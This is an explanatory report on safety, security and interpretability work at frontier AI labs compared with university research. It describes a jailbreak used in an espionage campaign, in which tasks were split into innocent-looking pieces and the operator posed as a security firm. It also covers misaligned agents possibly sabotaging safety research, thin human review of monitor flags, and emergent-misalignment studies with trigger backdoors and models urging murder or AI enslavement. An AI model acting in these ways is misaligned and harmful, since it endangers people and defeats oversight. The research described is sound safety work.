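# Working in the safety, policy and security teams of frontier AI labs, compared with academic research

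## What safety, policy and security teams do

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Most of their staff build, run or sell models. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, judges in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly help the company succeed and speed up progress towards more powerful AI. It identifies a handful of jobs that aim to reduce risk: technical safety research, some governance work, writing company rules for releasing models, and information security.

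Safety, policy and security teams at frontier AI labs study whether models are safe, protect them from theft and misuse, and deal with governments. Some of their work resembles university research, and some of their staff come straight from universities. But their employer owns and sells the models they study, and it also owns the computers and usage records they need to study them.

### The families of team

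Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Interpretability research studies a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. Anthropic's *Research*, an overview of the company's research groups, lists a separate team for each. Google DeepMind does both in its AGI Safety and Alignment Team (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Google DeepMind's job posting *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* lists tasks that include finding and fixing sources of misalignment in future Gemini models and simulating the risks that later systems may bring. Preferred applicants, according to the posting, have done applied safety research and have trained large models themselves. Alignment and interpretability teams produce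 papers, training methods, tests and software. Colleagues who train the company's models use this work first, and other researchers get whatever the company publishes.

Some safety researchers change the models that customers will use, which an author of alignment papers may never do. Google DeepMind (2026) advertises a senior post in its Gemini Safety group to develop new training methods for agents, which are models that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes a similar group that turns real failures into training material meant to prevent a repeat.

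Other staff test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team does this work. According to the job posting *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, the team measures capabilities, keeps protections on pace with them, and maintains OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required protections. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers requirements under those rules.

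The testers produce measurements and threat models, which are detailed accounts of who might do harm with a model and by what steps. *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, an OpenAI job posting, describes someone who writes these accounts for biological and cyber misuse and for loss of control over the AI itself, checks that the tests cover them, and estimates how much risk remains once protections are in place. Colleagues who design the protections and managers who must pay for them use the results. For the mitigations job, OpenAI looks for a PhD or other degree in computer science or a related field, at least two years in AI safety and at least four in research engineering, while for the threat modeler it names no degree and wants deep experience of risk analysis, for instance in security or national security.

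Anthropic's nearest counterpart is its Frontier Red Team (a red team attacks its own side's systems to find weak points), which writes for a wider audience. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes the team's purpose as turning technical findings into evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry.

Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a released model, such as classifiers (automatic filters that flag forbidden requests), account bans and threat investigations. Security teams protect the company itself. The most valuable thing they protect is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence* describes a security job investigating the company's own people through technical analysis and what the posting calls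 sensitive interviews. Anthropic's *Security Engineer* (2026) describes another, watching for governments and criminal groups that target the company. Security teams produce investigations, warnings and fixes for vulnerabilities, which the rest of the company uses. The work suits people with a background in security engineering or investigations more than people with a publication record. Job titles can confuse applicants, because Anthropic uses "threat intelligence" both for defending the company and for pursuing customers who misuse Claude.

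Policy staff also divide into two groups, one doing advocacy and the other research. When Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, a research body inside the company, it also expanded a separate Public Policy organisation. Public Policy does advocacy and advises lawmakers on issues where the company already has positions, such as export controls, model transparency and infrastructure investment. Its head, Sarah Heck, came from the payments firm Stripe and, before that, the White House National Security Council. The Institute does policy research. It combines the Frontier Red Team with a group that studies effects on jobs and the economy and a Societal Impacts team that, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, measures how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another. Its first hires included a fellow of Yale Law School who had been a research director at Google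 DeepMind, an economist who had studied AI's social effects at OpenAI, and Anton Korinek, an economics professor on leave from the University of Virginia.

The boundaries between these families differ between companies and change from month to month. Anthropic places its Frontier Red Team in a policy institute, while OpenAI's postings place Preparedness in a department called Safety Systems. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The following month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security,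 monitoring and safeguards, announced that more than 100 others would follow (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A posting may describe last year's arrangement, so anyone with an offer may want to ask whom the team reports to now.

### From training to release

When a lab is about to train a new model, security staff act first, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist. They limit who can access the computers and watch for intruders. Engineers then run pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a huge amount of text and other data.

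The resulting model can do a great deal but behaves erratically, so other teams fine-tune it, training it further on how to respond. Alignment researchers contribute methods, and safeguards staff advise on what the model should refuse and what it should handle with care. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes long discussions between safeguards staff and the fine-tuning team. When a test turns up harmful answers, they can work together to change the reward model (a scoring system that steers training) or the standing instructions given to the finished model. Anthropic's safeguards staff also brought in ThroughLine, an outside crisis support organisation, so that Claude would learn to talk about self-harm rather than simply refuse.

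Safeguards staff then test whether the model keeps to the company's usage policy when requests plainly violate it, in ambiguous cases and over long conversations. Another model grades most of the answers, and people check the grading. Specialists in dangerous capabilities measure whether the model would give an attacker real help. Outside bodies also run tests. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among those that have tested its models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* points out that government testers bring knowledge a company may lack, particularly in intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. Most outside testers have access to a model for a limited time. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive,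 Dario Amodei, wants the law to require stronger scrutiny from embedded evaluators, who are employed by an outside body but work inside a lab with access close to that of staff.

All this work informs the decision to launch a model. Testers report which capability thresholds the model has reached, if any, and whether the protections look adequate. Staff write up the tests in a system card, the safety report that a lab publishes with a model. Senior executives then decide whether to launch. A finding can change a launch without stopping it. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, safeguards staff concluded that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. They built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts, and the launch went ahead.

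After release, classifiers and investigators monitor for misuse, societal-impact researchers study how people use the model, and policy staff take the evidence to governments. Investigators pass what they learn to the teams that train the next model. In practice the steps overlap. Staff often use a new model inside the company well before its launch, so some of the risk begins before the public has access.

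### Safeguards and threat investigation

Safeguards work starts with writing rules. Anthropic's team drafts the usage policy for Claude. For each type of misuse it considers, the team weighs the likelihood and size of physical, psychological, economic and societal harms, and of harm to a person's autonomy. It then invites specialists in subjects such as terrorism or child safety to test the policy with hard prompts. In one such exercise during the 2024 US election, the team worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to look for cases in which Claude might give outdated voting information. Anthropic responded by adding a banner that sent users to an authoritative source.

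Enforcing the rules is an engineering problem. Several classifiers, which are versions of Claude, monitor conversations as they happen, each for one type of harm. If one detects harm, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Staff can also warn the account holder or close the account. Anthropic says the classifiers have to handle trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) without using too much computing power or blocking harmless requests. Setting the filters therefore means weighing missed abuse against annoyed customers, a small, daily tradeoff between safety and revenue.

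Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Ten thousand requests for political posts from linked accounts, for example, may be an influence campaign. Anthropic has software that summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together, which lets staff look for such patterns across an account. Staff also test the company's filters by attacking them. For some time the company paid outsiders through a bug bounty, which rewarded anyone who found a jailbreak (a way of talking a model past its protections). In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined, for filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete in October 2026, after the company's own comparison of an automated system with bounties run that year on the biological filters.

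The team's investigators take over where automatic filters fail. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes their procedure. They start with a lead from detection tools, colleagues, outside partners or public sources, then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They ban the accounts and share what they learned with the people who maintain the classifiers and, when relevant, with governments and the public.

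A case from 2025 shows the full procedure. In mid-September, Anthropic's investigators noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that Anthropic believes with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using the tool to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases. The operators had got round Claude's training by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and by telling Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Over ten days the investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts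 as they found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its classifiers and published the case in November.

Almost all of this account comes from Anthropic alone. Outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis because the company holds the conversation records, and the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent depends on how one counts work. Within a day, Anthropic publicly withdrew a claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. It also reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, which does not help advertise the product. The report is good evidence that the attack took place and of how a lab responds, but weaker evidence of how common such attacks are, because Anthropic sees only its own customers.

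Later publications also cover only selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance, biological misuse and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). The company calls these its most notable cases and warns that they are not typical. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. It chose accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the total number of bans was higher.

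The work calls for people a computer science department would seldom hire. Anthropic's job listing *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator* includes database and programming skills, experience of tracking hostile groups online, and a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience; a top-secret clearance helps. It also warns of disturbing material and of calls at weekends and on holidays. The head of the team, Jacob Klein, previously built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and worked on threat intelligence at Google, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. By July 2026 the company was also recruiting analysts of nuclear, chemical and biological harm (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*).

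### How a university post works

University researchers usually work in a small group led by one professor, with a few doctoral students and perhaps a postdoctoral researcher on a contract of a year or more. The university pays the professor to teach and do administration as well as research, but most of the money for students, postdocs and computing comes from grants. To get one, the professor sends a proposal to a public agency such as the US National Science Foundation, or to a charity or company, and other specialists assess it. A successful proposal typically pays for a few years of work. Many proposals fail, and writing them takes up much of a professor's time.

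Students do much of the research in universities, and they are there to learn. A doctorate takes three or four years in Britain and often five or six in the United States, so a professor picks problems that a beginner can finish and that will still matter when the thesis is done. A lab, unlike a professor, can put thirty experienced engineers on a question for six weeks and then drop it.

In peer review, researchers at other institutions read a paper, usually anonymously, and advise a journal or conference on whether to accept it. Most machine learning authors post the paper online before that process ends. Nobody at the university has to approve the findings, but ethics boards must clear studies on people, and a company that supplies money or data may have a contractual right to see a paper before its release.

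Tenure is the main protection for academics. In the US, a new professor has around six years to build a record. The university then collects opinions from outside experts and either grants a permanent post or lets the person go. A tenured professor can lose the job for misconduct or in a financial emergency, but in principle not for unwelcome conclusions. Students, postdocs and professors still waiting for the decision have much less protection, and are the most likely to be weighing an offer from a lab.

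### Three questions about any post

Job titles are a poor guide to influence. It is more useful to ask what someone in the post can decide, what they can only advise on, and what they can say in public.

A decision right is the authority to stop or change something, rather than only advise whoever has that authority. Anthropic's investigators have this right over accounts, which they can ban. When spies misused one of its tools, Anthropic addressed the larger question of whether to keep selling it as a company, and argued that the same abilities are crucial for defence. Narrow decision rights like the investigators' seem fairly common in safety work. Authority over a launch or the pace of training is much rarer and usually belongs to executives.

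Most safety staff have an advisory role. Google DeepMind's alignment team, according to its job posting, advises executive leadership on safety. OpenAI wants its threat modeler to explain to colleagues why expensive protections are worth having, so that role involves persuasion. Advice can strongly influence decisions when managers trust the adviser or when a published framework requires them to hear it. It can also have no effect, and outsiders rarely learn which happened because the company keeps both the advice and the response private.

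Staff who want to release research must first get the company's approval, through a process called publication review. Publishing is part of many of these jobs, and Anthropic promises that its Institute will report candidly on what the company learns, but the employer can still hold a paper back or ask for changes. Staff also owe the company confidentiality about much of what they see, and they often have money at stake, because part of their pay comes as shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. A tenured professor can publish criticism of a lab without asking anyone, but she may lack the access needed to find the problems, and she has no vote on the launch either.

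## Alignment research in a lab: the interpretability team at Google DeepMind

When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can see all of these numbers, and they can change some and rerun the model to see what happens. But the numbers have no labels, so nobody knows in advance what they mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work this out. Google DeepMind has a team for it within its AGI safety group.

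In 2025 the team had about eight people. Its head, Neel Nanda, was 26 and had no doctorate. He had worked on interpretability at Anthropic before joining DeepMind as an individual researcher, and he took over the team a few months later when the previous lead stepped down. Most public information about the job comes from the team's posts and a long interview Nanda gave to 80,000 Hours that year, so it is largely the manager's view.

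### From a question to a product

The team largely chooses its own problems. Nanda says that if the team expects something to become urgent in six or twelve months, it can start preparing now. How much of this freedom a new hire has depends on the manager, and Nanda warns that some industry teams want newcomers only as engineers or to work on one fixed agenda.

In interpretability, exploration often takes up more than half of a project, before anyone has a hypothesis worth testing. Researchers run many quick experiments and read a lot of model output. Nanda tells people to ask themselves every day or two whether they have learned anything, and to change tools if they haven't. Once researchers have a hypothesis, they design experiments that could prove it wrong. One project, for example, began with a model that seemed to act to preserve itself. If the model was merely confused by its instructions,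 rewording them should change its behaviour. The team concluded that it was confused. A lab has an interest in reaching that kind of conclusion, so it matters that outsiders can repeat the experiment.

The work needs more engineering than a doctorate usually teaches. Short scripts in a notebook are enough for much academic research, whereas a company's codebase has hundreds of authors and nobody can understand all of it. DeepMind's AGI safety group has a few engineers, led by Vikrant Varma, whose whole job is to speed up their colleagues' research. Nanda says they can be very useful even if they know little about machine learning.

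A related group, run by Arthur Conmy, tries to get interpretability techniques into the models that Google's customers use. The people responsible for Gemini decide whether to adopt a technique, and Nanda has found that they care about four things. The technique has to solve a problem they recognise, take little compute to run, and be easy to build into the software that serves the model. It also must not damage ordinary performance. For example, a monitor for cybercrime must almost never go off on normal traffic, and Nanda says academic papers often fail to check this.

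Academics tend to overlook this last difficulty. Anthropic once released a version of Claude that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge, made by strengthening one pattern in the model's activations. Nanda imagines doing the same in Gemini with a pattern for "be ethical". This would take very little extra computation, but engineers would have to alter a heavily optimised program that many other teams rely on, and each of those teams would have to check that nothing had broken. A filter that only reads the model's text meets much less resistance.

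The researchers look for allies on other teams. A team that wants a technique for its own reasons, even ones with little to do with safety, will help push for it, and adding a safety feature later then takes only a small change to something that already exists. Nanda's team also writes the code itself, because busy engineers are more likely to accept finished code than a request for their time. Staff can work on Gemini itself and on evaluations that outsiders may never see, which gives them a large advantage over a university group with an equally good idea.

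A few senior people, among them Nanda's manager Rohin Shah, advise the company's decision makers. Nanda thinks Shah has been very influential, mainly because people trust him as a technical adviser who says plainly which concerns are real and which are scaremongering. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a concern he attributed to Beth Barnes, who heads the evaluation nonprofit METR. She thinks many technical people join labs hoping to influence big decisions, but spend their days on research and may lack the skills to build consensus. Nanda sees some truth in this, but says most of his team don't try to influence decisions themselves and instead produce the evidence and working code that people like Shah need to make a case. This is plausible, but it means a junior researcher's influence depends on a few senior people who may leave.

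Written rules help too. When Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for cyberattack skills under DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, interest in protections suddenly grew, because the company had already said it would have them in place at the next threshold. Nanda likes such frameworks because they create the same urgency as a crisis without one having to happen.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

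For most of 2024, much of the interpretability field was enthusiastic about one tool, the sparse autoencoder, and the DeepMind team invested heavily in it.

The tool is meant to find the concepts a model uses. A model may have ten thousand numbers in its activations at a given layer, but it seems to use millions of concepts. It represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all the numbers, so each number is part of many patterns. Researchers therefore can't identify the concepts by reading the numbers one by one. They need to find the directions, and they don't know beforehand which concepts the model has.

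A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate neural network that learns from the activations of a larger one. It takes a list of activations, *x*, and computes a much longer list of values, called latents, often 100,000 or more. Nearly all of them must be zero for any given word. From the few that are active, it then tries to rebuild the original list by adding up one direction for each. In a common version, training minimises

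‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active latents),

where *x̂* is the rebuilt list and λ sets the price of each active latent. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few latents. The reasoning behind the second is that a real concept, such as a particular podcast, matters a great deal on rare occasions and not at all the rest of the time, while a random mixture of concepts matters slightly almost everywhere. After training, people or other models work out what each latent means by reading the text that activates it.

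This makes sparsity a proxy for meaning, but the sparsest representation isn't always the most meaningful. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours the example of a model that represents both "this word starts with E" and "this word is *elephant*". On the word "elephant", both should be active. An autoencoder can activate one fewer latent by folding the first fact into the second, but the other latent then represents "starts with E but isn't *elephant*", which isn't a useful concept. Researchers call this feature absorption. Training autoencoders also takes a lot of storage. The team used about 20 petabytes, by Nanda's estimate, to train a set for Gemma 2, a family of smaller Google models that anyone can download. It then released the autoencoders so that others could study them.

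A linear probe is far simpler. The researcher collects activations from prompts labelled harmful or harmless, then fits one weight for each number in the activations so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for the rest. This finds a single direction for a concept chosen in advance, so it can't reveal anything the researcher didn't think to look for, but it takes very little compute to run.

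In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all from the DeepMind team, published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, which compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with ordinary probes. They wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about, so they chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks. They expected probes to do well on prompts like those in the training data, but SAEs to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

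The team read activations from the twentieth layer of the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. It trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and held back 1,014 of the same kind for checking. Another 3,850 came from different datasets and included two jailbreaks absent from the training data. The team also added prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a nasty sentence.

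The team scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and on similar prompts, and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Classifiers built on a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Those built on about twenty latents fitted it and handled similar prompts well, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected them to do especially well. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

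The researchers then trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored only 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations when tested on prompts similar to the training prompts. On unfamiliar prompts they scored 0.048 lower, which showed that the reconstructions were missing information the task needed.

The team acknowledges that the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. Early on, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless examples turned out to respond to question marks, because the harmless set included questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. The team removed such accidental differences before the final comparison, which helped the linear probes, since they would probably have learned these differences too.

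Nanda also warned that people would find the probe's near-perfect score more impressive than they should, because attackers have had little chance to practise against probes. Nobody knows how well a probe would work once people were trying to beat it.

### Why the team changed course

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being. They expected to keep using the tool, particularly for debugging, but no longer expected it to transform the field, and they suspected that the field had put too much effort into it.

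One failed task is weak evidence for a decision like that. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the result wasn't really evidence about autoencoders. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few concepts. They may not, however good the concepts are, so he thought even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the probe. He also argued that the probe's success should lower one's opinion of interpretability in general, because using a probe as a plain classifier doesn't require understanding anything. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues were also unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should have won.

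Nanda answered that the probing result was only one reason among several. Attempts at other practical tasks had failed, flaws like feature absorption kept turning up, and the few successes looked niche or contrived. He argued that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be this hard to find uses for them. His team disagreed about how much the probing result should count. I think this broader argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on harmful intent being a fair test. But it assumes researchers looked in the right places, and Marks thinks they often chose badly.

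Work elsewhere pointed the same way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising, such as spotting poor data. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that early gains for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. The paper isn't fully independent confirmation, because Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a separate group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), found that autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the true features in artificial data the group had built. Real models may differ from artificial data, but the test is useful because nobody knows the true features of a real model.

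Autoencoders have done better when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In an experiment at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and had several teams race to find it. A team with autoencoders won easily, though Marks has since said that searching the training data by meaning also works well for this task. In another study, autoencoders beat the established methods at suggesting why readers click on some headlines more than others. Peng, Movva and colleagues generalise from such cases in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), arguing that autoencoders may be weak for acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones. Nanda had reached much the same view by 2025.

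Smith and colleagues present the change of direction as the team's own decision, made on scientific grounds, which fits Nanda's account of the team's autonomy. The staff had authority over their own research that they do not have over Gemini.

University researchers could certainly have run the test. Joshua Engels, second author on the Kantamneni paper, was working on a doctorate in interpretability until Nanda persuaded him to drop out a few years early and join the DeepMind team. The paper appeared at a leading machine learning conference, so a negative result needn't be a wasted year for a student. Students would also have been free to change topic. Nanda thinks a doctorate is often the better place to start a new research agenda, because supervisors are often fine with students doing what they like, and managers in industry give less freedom.

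Academics find it harder to change direction afterwards. A student halfway through a thesis on autoencoders has to find a new question and make the old chapters fit it. A professor may have promised the work in a grant proposal and have students who depend on it. The DeepMind team kept its salaries and computers, so the whole group could turn to something else. A professor with flexible funding and new students could probably have switched as quickly, but would be lucky to have both. However, a professor who still believed in autoencoders could have kept working on them, while a DeepMind researcher who wanted to do the same would probably have needed Nanda's consent.

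### The pragmatic agenda

At first the team listed a few new directions, such as comparing versions of a model to see what training had changed, and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. By late 2025 it had a general approach. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift from reverse-engineering models as fully as possible to solving particular problems that matter for making AGI go well. The team chooses problems it is well placed to tackle and measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today as stand-ins for a more distant goal.

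One of Nanda's favourite examples of a proxy task comes from Bartosz Cywiński, whom he supervised in MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers. Cywiński trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word never appeared in the training data, but the model learned it because that was the easiest way to produce good hints. When the researchers tried to extract the word, several techniques succeeded a decent fraction of the time, including autoencoders and some methods that never looked inside the model. A secret word is much simpler than a secret goal, but everyone can agree on whether a technique has found it.

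The team also recommends starting with simple tools: prompting, probes, reading the model's written reasoning, or steering (adding a direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour). Researchers should invent something more complex only after these have failed. They can still follow their curiosity, but they should set a time limit and then check their findings on a proxy task. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

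One objection is that research with a plan for being useful will miss the discoveries that matter most. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* imagines Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Some of Nanda's colleagues raise a version of this objection, telling him that the ambitious programme produced autoencoders, which he agrees are useful, and that it may produce better tools if people persist. He doesn't share this view but thinks it is reasonable.

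A second worry is that the agenda suits the employer, since a company selling a chatbot needs cheap monitors for current models. Nanda doesn't mind this. He holds that safety work which doesn't make models more capable is probably bad safety work, because the goal is a model that does what people want. He cares whether a project helps safety more than it helps capabilities in general. One objection is that the company would then do the work anyway, but he says it would do so late and in a hurry. The usual fix for a safety problem is to add more training examples. He expects this to fail for deception, because a model might learn to hide it better, so he wants other tools ready beforehand.

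I find this convincing for problems that already show up in today's products, but less so for others, because a proxy task can only measure what somebody thought to build into it. The team would like academics to adopt the pragmatic approach too. But if the labs are concentrating on it, universities have some reason to continue the more ambitious research, especially as they don't have a product to improve.

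### What AI agents change

Nanda expected AI to speed up interpretability at least as much as other kinds of AI research. Much of the work involves writing small new programs, which coding assistants do better than editing large existing ones. Interpretability also needs less computing power than training models does. He noticed that his latest group of MATS researchers was more productive than earlier groups and guessed that language models were the main reason. At that point, the models were helping newcomers more than experts.

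That was in 2025, and the tools have improved a lot since. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the labs have disclosed. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people had a meaningful role only in setting the direction.

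The figures come from the companies, which each count differently, and none of them is about DeepMind's interpretability team. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, argue for government monitoring, but they find that people still set the higher-level direction of research and make the important decisions about whether to go ahead. A count of code or agent hours doesn't measure the quality of research, because an agent can write a good program to test a bad idea.

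Choosing a research direction may be among the last tasks that AI agents take over, and Nanda's account of how researchers learn suggests why. A programmer finds out within minutes or hours whether code works, but someone who chooses a project may wait months to find out whether it was a good choice, and so gets far fewer chances to learn. Nanda calls this judgement research taste, and usually tells beginners not to worry about it until they have learned to code and run experiments. That advice may become outdated. If agents write the code and run the experiments, new researchers will have to show taste much earlier, after doing less of the routine work that used to teach it. A good supervisor, at a university or in a lab, then becomes even more valuable.

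Safety research has a further problem because the AI agents doing it may themselves be under investigation, and a misaligned model could sabotage the research meant to expose it. Nanda thinks the danger is greatest where results depend on judgement. He puts interpretability somewhere in the middle, because people can repeat its experiments but still have to interpret the results. Human attention is already scarce. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Nanda suggests that researchers could usefully spend time now designing agendas for automated researchers to pursue later at scale, and finding ways to check that work.

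## One finding studied outside and inside a lab: emergent misalignment

Researchers outside OpenAI discovered an odd effect, emergent misalignment, in GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT. They could not see inside the model. In June 2025 a team at OpenAI investigated the effect with sparse autoencoders and became more hopeful about the tool, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from three months earlier. The outside researchers and the OpenAI team studied the same effect in the same model, so their work allows a fairly direct comparison of research outside and inside a lab.

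### The discovery

Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led the original study, with university co-authors including Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at Warsaw University of Technology. Owain Evans left Oxford in 2022 to found the nonprofit. The lead researcher, Jan Betley, works at Truthful AI, although El País' *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026) places him at the University of California, Berkeley. The study is therefore good evidence of what independent researchers can do, but only partly evidence about universities.

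The group had set out to test how much language models can report about themselves. It fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50 per cent chance of $100 over a certain $50. The examples never used the word "risk", yet a model trained on them described its own decisions as bold and risk-seeking. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which has weaknesses that hackers could exploit. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the resulting model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. Sztyber-Betley suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. Then the researchers asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, and got answers that recommended taking expired medicine, killing a husband and letting AI enslave humans. They named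 the effect emergent misalignment.

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for simple programs, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed vulnerability. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on a small set of unrelated questions, while the original model almost never did. On a larger set the rate was 5.9 per cent, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of questions.

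*Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025), a talk given two months after the paper appeared, describes controls that help narrow down the cause. Training on secure code produced no misalignment, and training on insecure code produced almost none when the user had asked for it and given an educational reason. Since the code was insecure with or without that request, the misalignment seems to come from examples in which the assistant deceives a trusting beginner. The group also trained a jailbroken model to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model mostly refused such requests, but it gave malicious answers to innocent questions far more often than the jailbroken model did.

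The researchers could also hide the effect. They trained a model to write insecure code only when a prompt contained a certain trigger, and the misaligned answers then appeared only with the trigger. A tester who didn't know about the trigger would have found nothing wrong. In another experiment, they replaced the code with lists of numbers that included 666 and other numbers with bad associations. This also produced misaligned answers, provided the test questions had a format similar to the training data.

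GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and smaller model, showed the effect less often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini didn't show it unless the researchers asked for code, and the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time. Betley told El País that more capable models are better at generalising, and that emergent misalignment is the dark side of that ability. But the comparison covers few models, and later work found strong effects in much smaller ones.

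Evans offered a tentative explanation. A malicious assistant would sabotage a beginner's code much more often than an honest one would, so training can make the insecure answers more probable by making the assistant slightly more malicious at each step. Malice about code alone would be enough, but nothing in the 6,000 examples pushes the model to stay good on other subjects. The results fit this explanation, but testing it directly required looking at what had changed inside GPT-4o.

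### What OpenAI could examine

Outsiders fine-tune GPT-4o through a paid online service. They can submit training examples and use the resulting model, but they can't inspect its weights or activations, which stay on OpenAI's computers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, could read and change those activations. They also had some of GPT-4o's original training text, and "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI trains to answer every request and uses for internal tests.

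The team first widened the experiment by having GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with answers that were correct, subtly wrong or absurdly wrong. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any subject caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When the team asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it listed robbing a bank first. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the absurd ones, and they are also harder for a human checker to spot.

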